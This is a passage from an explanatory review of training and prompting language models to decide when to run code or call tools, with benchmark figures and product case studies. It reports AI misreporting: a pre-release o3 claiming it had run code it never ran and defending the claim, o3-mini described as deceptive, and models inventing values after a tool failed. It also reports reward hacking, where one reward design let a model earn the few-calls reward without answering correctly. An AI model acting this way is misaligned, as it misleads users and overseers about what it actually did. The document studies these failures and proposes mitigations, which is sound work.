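| None | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| Imitation only, with interpreter | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, text only | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, with interpreter | 67.0% | 49.3% |

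The version with the interpreter took 400 training steps, compared with 1,080 for the text-only version. The proportional saving in time was probably smaller, because each step with the interpreter has to wait for programs to run.

By the end of reinforcement learning, about 98% of the model's answers contained code. The programs had nearly five times as many lines as at the start and appeared earlier in the answer. The average answer shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 as programs replaced written calculations. The model also learned to repair programs after an error message, although the team had included no examples of this. Such repairs peaked early in training, then became rarer as more programs worked the first time.

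Feng and colleagues take these changes as evidence that the model learned when to call the interpreter. A model that runs code on 98% of problems has mainly learned to call it almost always. Running code that often may be right for AIME, but the result doesn't show that the model would leave code out when it isn't needed.

*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) provides a better test. Fang and Sun trained smaller Qwen2.5 models with ReTool's recipe and tested them on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.83 calls per problem and got 91.0% right. A version trained to avoid unneeded calls averaged 0.02 calls per problem and got 92.8% right, so hardly any of the calls had been necessary.

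### Many kinds of task

A model trained on competition mathematics has few chances to learn that text can work better than code. CodeSteer, by Chen and colleagues, covers 37 tasks, including puzzles, planning and text editing. It trains a much smaller Llama model to guide GPT-4o, without changing GPT-4o itself. The guide reads GPT-4o's latest answer and either accepts it or prompts GPT-4o to try again, for instance in code instead of text. A script also checks each program for features such as loops and searches, because a program without them may only print a guessed answer.

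The team trained the guide first on 12,000 sequences of guidance, then on 5,500 pairs of better and worse guidance. To rank the guidance in each pair, a right answer accepted in round i scored 15 − i points and a wrong answer scored −i. A wrong answer in round 2 therefore scored higher than a wrong answer in round 5, which could have taught the guide to give up early. To prevent this, the team kept only pairs in which at least one option had a positive score.

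The team scored each method by dividing its success rate on each task by the best rate any method achieved on that task, then averaging across tasks. GPT-4o scored 53.3 with the question alone, 70.5 with OpenAI's interpreter and 86.4 with the guide. On the nine tasks that the guide hadn't trained on, the score rose from 34.5 to 81.3. Another trained model, which chose only once between code and text, scored 77.9 on all 37 tasks, so much of the benefit did not require repeated guidance.

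The guide didn't help on every task. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 37% to 29% on BoxNet, where robot arms move boxes to their targets, from 54% to 46% on a task called Pooling, and from 42% to 40% on arithmetic with invented operations. Each task had only 100 questions, so chance could explain these drops. The guide also raised three other models' average scores on five tasks, but Mistral Large's score fell from 60% to 41% on a chess puzzle about placing queens.

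Some of the same researchers then trained models to choose when to run code. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled 144 tasks, using 107 for training and 37 for testing. They collected 6,500 correct solutions from GPT-4o for the models to imitate. In reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned 1 point, following the required format added 0.1, breaking it subtracted 0.1, and taking more than six turns subtracted 0.1. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B.

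| Condition | Accuracy on the 37 test tasks |
|---|---|
| Text only, no extra training | 44.1% |
| Interpreter available, no extra training | 44.4% |
| After imitation | 60.1% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning as well | 63.6% |
| After reinforcement learning with sorted problems | 72.4% |

The interpreter made almost no difference until the model had trained with it. After the full training, the model scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, which got 70.9% with its interpreter.

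Ordinary reinforcement learning added little because many problems were too easy or too hard. The algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards from several attempts at each problem, five in this case. If all five are right or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. This happens 6% of the time when the model has a 50% chance of success, but 77% of the time when it has a 95% chance. Mixing tasks made the problem worse. Reinforcement learning on a single task raised accuracy by up to 27.4 points, but training on all 107 tasks raised it by only 3.3. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also reports that many training prompts produce no learning signal.

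The remedy was to estimate the success rate p on each problem from 20 attempts, some in text and some with code, and score the problem as 4p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. Training began with the highest-scoring problems and added the others in stages, though the last stage brought little improvement.

Accuracy on some tasks stayed at or near zero even after this training, which the team attributes to the limits of the original model. On the test tasks from Big-Bench-Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, imitation alone lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 77.3%. Reinforcement learning with sorted problems then raised it to 86.5%. A second round of reinforcement learning did not improve it further.

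These results measure accuracy and don't show whether the model chose code on the questions that needed it. Correct output from code also doesn't always lead to a correct answer. In one example in the paper, GPT-5 answered wrongly in text. When the researchers told it to use code, its program produced the right answer, but GPT-5 still gave the wrong one.

### How rewards cause overuse and underuse

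Rewarding a model only for correctness can favour tool calls that hardly help, but penalising calls can remove ones that help a lot. Suppose the model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and faces three kinds of problem.

| Problem | Average reward without code | Calls needed with code | Average reward with code | With code and a 0.05 penalty per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
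| Hard | 0.60 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Long | 0.60 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Without a penalty for calls, the model gets a higher reward by running code on all three problems, even the easy one, where code fixes only one answer in 100. The penalty removes the incentive to run code on the easy problem but keeps it on the hard one. However, the long problem takes eight calls, for a total penalty of 0.40, so the model now gets a higher reward by answering it without code, even though it then gets 35 more answers wrong per 100.

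*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) points out that a fixed limit on the number of calls has a similar effect, because it cuts off solutions that need many steps. The paper also warns that strong penalties can make training unstable.

### Penalties on calls

SMART, a method from early 2025, reduces unneeded tool calls by training models to imitate examples. According to *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), these examples call a tool only when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. SMART models made 24% fewer calls and performed 37% better overall.

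Wang and colleagues put the incentive into the reward instead. In the simpler version of their method, OTC, an answer with m calls earns

reward = cos(mπ / (2m + c)) × correctness,

where correctness is 1 or 0 and c sets how gently the reward falls. With c = 4, the value in their search experiments, a right answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.50 with four.

The reward multiplies a term for correctness by a term for making few calls, so a wrong answer earns 0 however few calls the model makes. When the two terms were added instead, the model learned to earn the reward for making few calls without answering correctly.

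However, multiplying doesn't prevent underuse. If a model is right 85% of the time without a call and 95% of the time with one, its average reward is 0.85 without the call and 0.82 with it. Training therefore rewards the model for skipping a call that would correct 10 answers in 100.

The second version compares m with n, the fewest calls the model has used in any correct answer to the same question. If n is above zero, the first factor becomes sin(mπ / (m + n)), which equals 1 when m = n, so the model isn't penalized for making two calls on a question that always takes two. If the model has ever answered the question correctly without a call, n is zero and the first formula applies, even if that answer was a lucky guess.

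The table compares models with and without the call penalty. The search rows use the simpler version of OTC, and the code rows use the second version.

| Tool, model size and test | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 3B, Natural Questions | 40.3% right, 1.74 calls | 35.5% right, 1.01 calls |
| Search, 7B, Natural Questions | 44.9% right, 3.28 calls | 44.6% right, 1.04 calls |
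| Code, 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.3% right, 2.2 calls | 20.0% right, 1.1 calls |
| Code, 7B, AIME 2024 | 36.7% right, 2.1 calls | 36.7% right, 0.7 calls |
| Code, 7B, AIME 2025 | 26.7% right, 2.1 calls | 23.3% right, 0.8 calls |

The 7B search model made about a third as many calls with almost no loss of accuracy, while the 3B model lost nearly five points. In the code tests, each drop of 3.3 points is one AIME problem, so these results are too coarse to show whether the penalty reduces accuracy.

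*CARE-PO* (2026) criticises using n as a reference because n depends on the model's own attempts and shifts as the model changes. Each trained model also has a fixed balance between tool calls and accuracy, so a developer who wants a different one has to train again.

Fang and Sun found a further problem with penalties in GRPO. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose all four attempts in a group are correct, two use one call each and two use none, and each call lowers the reward by 0.1. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Two correct and two wrong answers would produce the same advantages. Training therefore pushes the model away from a correct answer with one call as strongly as from a wrong answer. Shrinking the penalty to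 0.001 wouldn't help, because the division scales it back up.

AdaTIR calculates separate advantages for correctness and for calls, then limits the call advantage so that it can't outweigh correctness. It also exempts difficult problems from the penalty for calls. With the 7B model, calls on AIME 2024 fell from 2.02 to 1.45 per problem while accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. On AMC 2023, calls fell from 1.44 to 1.02, but accuracy also fell, from 74.7% to 72.3%. When Fang and Sun took the interpreter away, the model still beat the version trained without the penalty by 4.8 points on AIME 2024, so it had become better at solving problems in text.

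*Act Wisely* (Yan et al., 2026) also separates the two signals when training a model that works with images. The model first learns to solve the task and then to rely less on tools.

AdaTIR measures difficulty crudely. It penalises calls on any problem that the model gets right more than 20% of the time with the interpreter available, so a problem that the model can solve only with code can count as easy.

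### Training on what the model can do alone

Rewarding the right choice requires determining whether the model being trained needed the tool. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) has another model, GPT-5 Nano, judge each call and subtracts 0.5 points for each one rated unnecessary. The judge decides whether a competent model could manage without the tool, so a weak model may lose points for a call it needed.

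*ToolVision* (2026) directly measures whether a question needs a tool, for tools that read text in images or locate objects. The model answers each question 16 times with its tools off, and the questions it answers unreliably are treated as needing a tool. On those questions, the model gets a bonus if it uses a tool successfully and answers correctly, and no penalty if it answers without one.

In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) used a method called CARL to train Qwen2.5 models together with a critic, an added component that estimates the probability that the final answer is right. Before the main training, the critic learned from the models' own attempts with and without tools.

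The critic then estimates the chance of success before each call, after the tool returns its result, and after the model summarises that result. The reward for each stage is the change in the estimate. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.40, rises to 0.90 after a search and falls to 0.85 because the summary leaves something out. If the final answer is right, the search gets +0.50, the summary −0.05 and the answer +0.15. These add up to 0.60, the gap between the first estimate and 1, or certain success. On an easy question, the estimate might be 0.97 both before and after the search, so the search gets no reward, whereas ordinary training would have rewarded it along with the rest of the successful attempt.

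On questions that the 7B model could answer without tools, CARL searched 53% less often and was 9.8 points more accurate than a model trained with Search-R1, a standard method that rewards only the final answer. The study doesn't make this comparison for code, because Search-R1 doesn't support a calculator or Python.

Kumar and colleagues also report that the critic distinguished questions the 7B model could answer alone from those that needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.93. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because a critic could score well just by recognising which test set a question came from. The model could answer 97% of the GSM8K problems alone but only 7% of the MuSiQue questions, which require combining several facts. If the AUROC covers all five test sets equally, a critic that recognised only the test set would score about 0.87.

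Kumar and colleagues also define need much more strictly than Cheng and colleagues do. They count a question as answerable alone if the model gets it right at least once in five attempts, whereas Cheng and colleagues count it as needing a tool if the model fails at least once in ten. A question that a model gets right half the time would therefore usually need a tool by Cheng's definition but not by Kumar's.

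### Tasks unlike the training set

Several teams tested their models on tasks outside the training data. The 14B R1-Code-Interpreter model rose from 40.1% to 50.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 30.0% to 42.0% on AIME. In another experiment, the same team left all of Big-Bench-Hard out of the training data, and the model did about as well on it as before. These results suggest that the skill transfers, although accuracy can improve without the model getting better at choosing when to run code.

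CARL's largest gain over earlier reinforcement learning methods was on MuSiQue, which its training had excluded. The gain was 8.3 points with the 7B model and 12.5 with the 3B model. The simpler version of OTC made the 7B model more accurate on all five new sets of search questions, but made the 3B model less accurate on four of them and no better on the fifth.

Most of these experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best models of 2026. The results show that training can change when a model calls a tool, and that the details of the reward matter. They don't show how much a frontier model would gain, since it needs code on fewer questions and has already had extensive training. Software can also check the answers to these tasks, which it can't do for many everyday requests.

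Small differences between the methods' scores mean little, because Liu and colleagues found that the random seed, the system prompt and the way the software formats earlier turns can change tool-calling scores substantially. Training also hasn't stopped models from making too few or too many tool calls. *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) reports that models that combine reasoning with tools often still make both errors, and sometimes reason at length after a tool has returned its result.

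## What happens in products people use

The company behind a product chooses the model's tools and standing instructions, and decides how much of the model's work the user sees. Much of the evidence about products comes from recorded conversations, published instructions and companies' reports on their own features. It is less controlled than the experiments above, but it covers systems that millions of people use.

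### ChatGPT Voice and the word "seventeen"

On 13 September 2026, a content creator known as Husk posted a video in which he asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen", which has four. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that ChatGPT answered three, spelled the word correctly, and again counted three. Husk objected repeatedly, but ChatGPT did not change its answer before the clip ended.

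An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that the voice mode was using an older model, GPT-Live-1, although ChatGPT had indicated in the video that it was using GPT-6. The employee said GPT-Live-1 could have delegated the question to a stronger model but didn't. Husk asked why his objections hadn't made it delegate, and the employee called this a "good point".

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time, and decides many times per second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or call a tool. It can hand questions that need a web search, deeper reasoning or more complex work to a text model (GPT-5.5 at the July launch). As with any tool call, the handoff happens only if the voice model starts it.

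The video contains three separate failures. The wrong count is a failure of execution. Tokens partly hide the letters of a word, which may explain the model's first answer, but before its second answer the model had written out each letter separately. It spelled the word without keeping a running count. Its earlier answer of three may also have made it more likely to repeat the mistake, just as earlier errors made later ones more likely in the running totals that Sinha and colleagues tested.

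The model's failure to delegate is an example of tool underuse. The video doesn't show whether the model mistook the question for an easy one or failed to act on a sign that it was hard. The need for quick replies explains the failure at most partly, because OpenAI runs delegated work in the background without interrupting the conversation. The model may also have learned not to delegate such questions, because counting letters doesn't sound like deeper reasoning or complex work.

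The third failure is that the model didn't check its answer when Husk challenged it. An answer is much more likely to be wrong if the user objects to it. Suppose a model gets 95% of such questions right, and users object to 80% of its wrong answers but only 2% of its right ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer was right falls from 95% to 32%. Under the decision rule in the section on theory, a tool call that was barely worth making before the objection would be well worth making after it.

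One clip shows that this failure can happen, but not how often. Husk is known for videos of the voice mode failing, so he has little reason to post its correct answers. But the failure has happened more than once. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* reports that he asked about the same word the day after GPT-Live-1 came out in July, and the model answered two. Another user found that the model miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

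These examples are still hand-picked from an enormous number of conversations. OpenAI reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. If each person asked one question a week and one answer in a million went this badly, there would be about 150 such failures every week. To estimate the failure rate, someone would have to ask about many words, each in a fresh conversation, and report every result. If 300 such trials produced no failures, the failure rate would probably be below 1%.

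### Counting instructions in Claude's system prompts

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company puts before each conversation. Companies can use it to make a model follow a step-by-step procedure that it would otherwise skip. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) contains the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since July 2024. For about seven months, these prompts included an instruction for counting letters.

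| Date of prompt | Model | Instruction on counting |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July and 9 September 2024 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | None |
| 22 October and 22 November 2024 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Write a number after each word, letter or character when counting a few of them. For a long text, offer an approximate count and explain that an accurate one would require copying out each item. |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Assign a number to each word, letter or character, and answer only after doing so. |
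| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | None |

For "seventeen", the procedure gives s, e (1), v, e (2), n, t, e (3), e (4), n. The last number is the answer, so the model never has to look back over the letters and count the e's. ChatGPT Voice spelled out the letters but left out the numbers.

The 2024 prompts already had a general instruction to work through mathematics and logic problems step by step. Anthropic added the counting rule anyway, which suggests the general instruction wasn't enough. But Anthropic published no figures on how much the rule helped or how often Claude followed it.

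In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) noticed that the rule had disappeared and asked Claude Sonnet 4 how many r's are in "strawberry". It answered correctly both on Claude's website and through the API, where Anthropic's system prompt doesn't apply. Training had probably made the instruction unnecessary for that word. This is a weak test of counting in general, because "strawberry" is the example that developers are most likely to have fixed.

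At the same time, Anthropic removed a second procedure, an instruction to quote every condition of a classic puzzle before solving it, in case the user had changed one. Willison gave Claude Sonnet 4 a riddle in which a surgeon who is explicitly the boy's father says he can't operate on his son. The model wrongly concluded that the boy must have two fathers. Restoring the instruction didn't fix the answer, so including a procedure in the prompt doesn't always help.

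The May 2025 prompt also covers Husk's situation. Claude is supposed to think the issue through before accepting a user's correction, because users make mistakes too. This is a better rule than always giving in or always standing firm, provided the model checks its answer.

Anthropic's more recent instructions focus more on tools than on written steps. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 instructs the model to look for missing information with a tool before asking the user, and to search for a suitable tool before saying it can't do something. It also includes instructions to run checks, either with the analysis tool or by working through test cases by hand. The published prompts are incomplete, however. Willison points out that in 2025 Anthropic left out Claude's tool descriptions, which contained detailed rules about when to search the web.

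### Claims to have run code

A model can also skip a calculation and report that it did one. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. In 71 transcripts, the model claimed to have run code on its own laptop, "outside of ChatGPT", and copied the numbers into its answer. When users questioned such claims, it often defended them with elaborate explanations. Transluce found that o1 and o3-mini also misrepresented what they could do.

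The 71 transcripts came from more than 1,000 conversations, but these numbers can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because people and AI agents conducted the conversations to look for surprising behaviour. Some also pressed the model to explain its answers. The study shows that a model's detailed account of running a program isn't evidence that it ran one.

Models seem especially likely to make such claims when asked to execute code exactly. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini some code and told it to work out the result by following the algorithm exactly as written. Based on the model's written reasoning, they describe its behaviour as intentional deception, and they suspect that one of OpenAI's training methods caused it. They also propose other explanations and experiments to test them. A model without an interpreter can respond honestly to a request like theirs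 only by carrying out every step in writing or admitting that it can't.

### When a tool returns nothing usable

A model can invent an answer even when it actually calls a tool. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what models do when they call the right tool correctly but the tool fails. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company records, such as the balance of a particular account. The software forced the model to call the tool and always returned something unusable. The model could retry but got the same result each time.

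The correct response was to report that the lookup had failed. The researchers counted a reply as dishonest if the model stated an invented value without any warning, such as a balance of $4,182.30, or blamed a made-up restriction, such as not having permission to view balances.

The main results cover the 688 questions within the tool's stated scope. When prompted to base its answer on the value the tool returned, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash replied dishonestly to 97 of these questions (14.1%). Nearly all of these replies stated a value. Without that instruction, the rate was 10.2%.

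The rate depended mostly on whether the tool reported that it had failed.

| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted value | OK | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | OK | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date information | OK | 18.6% |
| A record without the needed field | OK | 14.0% |
| An empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| A record cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0% |
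| A timeout | Error | 0% |

The model always reported the error honestly when the tool returned one, but it replied dishonestly an average of 18.8% of the time when the tool wrongly reported success. The overall rate of 14.1% is based on an equal mix of the eight failures, so the rate in a real system could be much higher or lower. It also includes replies that only repeated a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" or garbled text as if it were the value. These errors would mislead fewer users than an invented bank balance.

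Sethi and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a short instruction to the prompt. Before answering, the model had to write a line stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". Dishonest replies fell from 97 to 6, or 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the tool's result, without giving it a way to report failure, lowered the rate only to 6.5%.

The same instruction also helped, though less, with prompts from three frameworks for building agents. With the CrewAI prompt, for example, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the questions reserved for the final test. None of the nine frameworks the team examined has instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

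Every tool result in the experiment was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. A developer would need to check that the model still uses good results before adopting the instruction. Most of the tests used one model from 2025, with simulated tools. Three other models likewise fabricated more often when the prompt told them to rely on the tool's value, and the smaller ones had higher fabrication rates.

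### One program that makes many calls

When a task needs many tool calls, a model that combines the results itself can make the execution errors that tools are supposed to prevent. In November 2025, Anthropic introduced an alternative called programmatic tool calling. As in the *I-PTC* experiments, the model writes one program that makes the calls, and only the final result returns to the model.

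Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding which members of a 20-person team exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary calls, Claude requests each person's expenses separately. More than 2,000 expense items enter its text, and it has to add up each person's total and compare it with the right limit. With programmatic calling, the process is:

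1. Claude writes a Python program that fetches the team, the budget limits and everyone's expenses.
2. The program runs in an isolated environment and pauses whenever it needs a result from one of the company's tools.
3. The results go to the program instead of to Claude. The program adds up the expenses and compares each total with the limit.
4. Claude receives only the names, totals and limits of the two or three people who overspent.

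Anthropic reports that the method reduced average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. It also saves time, because the model no longer has to run again after every call. Accuracy improved less, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a set of benchmarks. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks these tests included.

The method suits tasks that involve a lot of data but need only a summary, tasks with three or more dependent calls, and tasks that repeat one operation on many items, such as checking 50 servers. It offers little for a single quick lookup, and it is a poor choice when the model needs to interpret the intermediate results, for example to judge whether each expense was reasonable. By May 2026, developers could also use the method on Amazon's cloud platform, as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Implementing programmatic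 tool calling on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) explains with a similar example.

The work of Sethi and colleagues implies a risk in hiding intermediate results from Claude. If a fault made the expense tool return an empty list for one person, Anthropic's example program would calculate a total of zero and treat that person as within budget. Claude would see only the final list, with no sign of a problem. The program also adds up every expense it receives, so its answer is right only if the tool returns travel expenses and nothing else. A safer program would check the data and stop with an error if anything was missing.

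### Directions for users

In a 2025 forum post, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Sotala writes that, in his experience, models often know the best method when asked about it directly but fail to apply it without that prompting. He asked Claude how it would find the shortest series of moves in a type of puzzle, and it named a suitable algorithm. When he then gave it a specific puzzle, it wrote and ran a program that found the correct 15-move solution. His evidence comes from individual chats with models that are now old, and he expected companies to fix the particular failures he described.

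Nobody seems to have tested the following steps as a complete routine, but each has some support from the evidence above. They are worth the effort for long calculations, exact counts and searches through many possibilities.

1. **Ask for the method first.** Describe the type of problem and ask how to solve it reliably. A user who understands the method can catch a wrong approach before any calculation begins.
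2. **Ask for code that carries out the method.** The program should calculate the answer from the original data. Chen and colleagues found programs that only evaluated a guess the model had already made, so a request to "use code" may not be enough.
3. **Ask the model to run the program and show the output.** Tong and colleagues found that writing code without running it gave no measurable benefit over reasoning in prose. For the letters in "seventeen", the program is `print("seventeen".count("e"))`, and the output is 4.
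4. **Check that a call occurred.** Many products display tool calls separately from the reply, with the program and its output. A code block in the reply, or a statement that the model ran the code, isn't proof. If there is no record of a call, the user can run the program on their own computer.
5. **Check the output before relying on the answer.** The final answer should match it, and an empty or garbled result should count as a failure. It also helps to tell the model in advance to report any tool result that it can't use.

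If no interpreter is available, the user can ask for a written procedure that leaves a result at each step, such as numbering every e. This is likely to work better than repeating "it's four" to a voice assistant, because it gives the model a new calculation to do. ChatGPT Voice lets users choose a higher reasoning level, but OpenAI's description suggests that this mainly changes the model that receives questions the voice model delegates. If the voice model doesn't delegate, the setting may make no difference. A question that needs an exact answer is therefore better typed into a text chat, where the user can see whether code ran.
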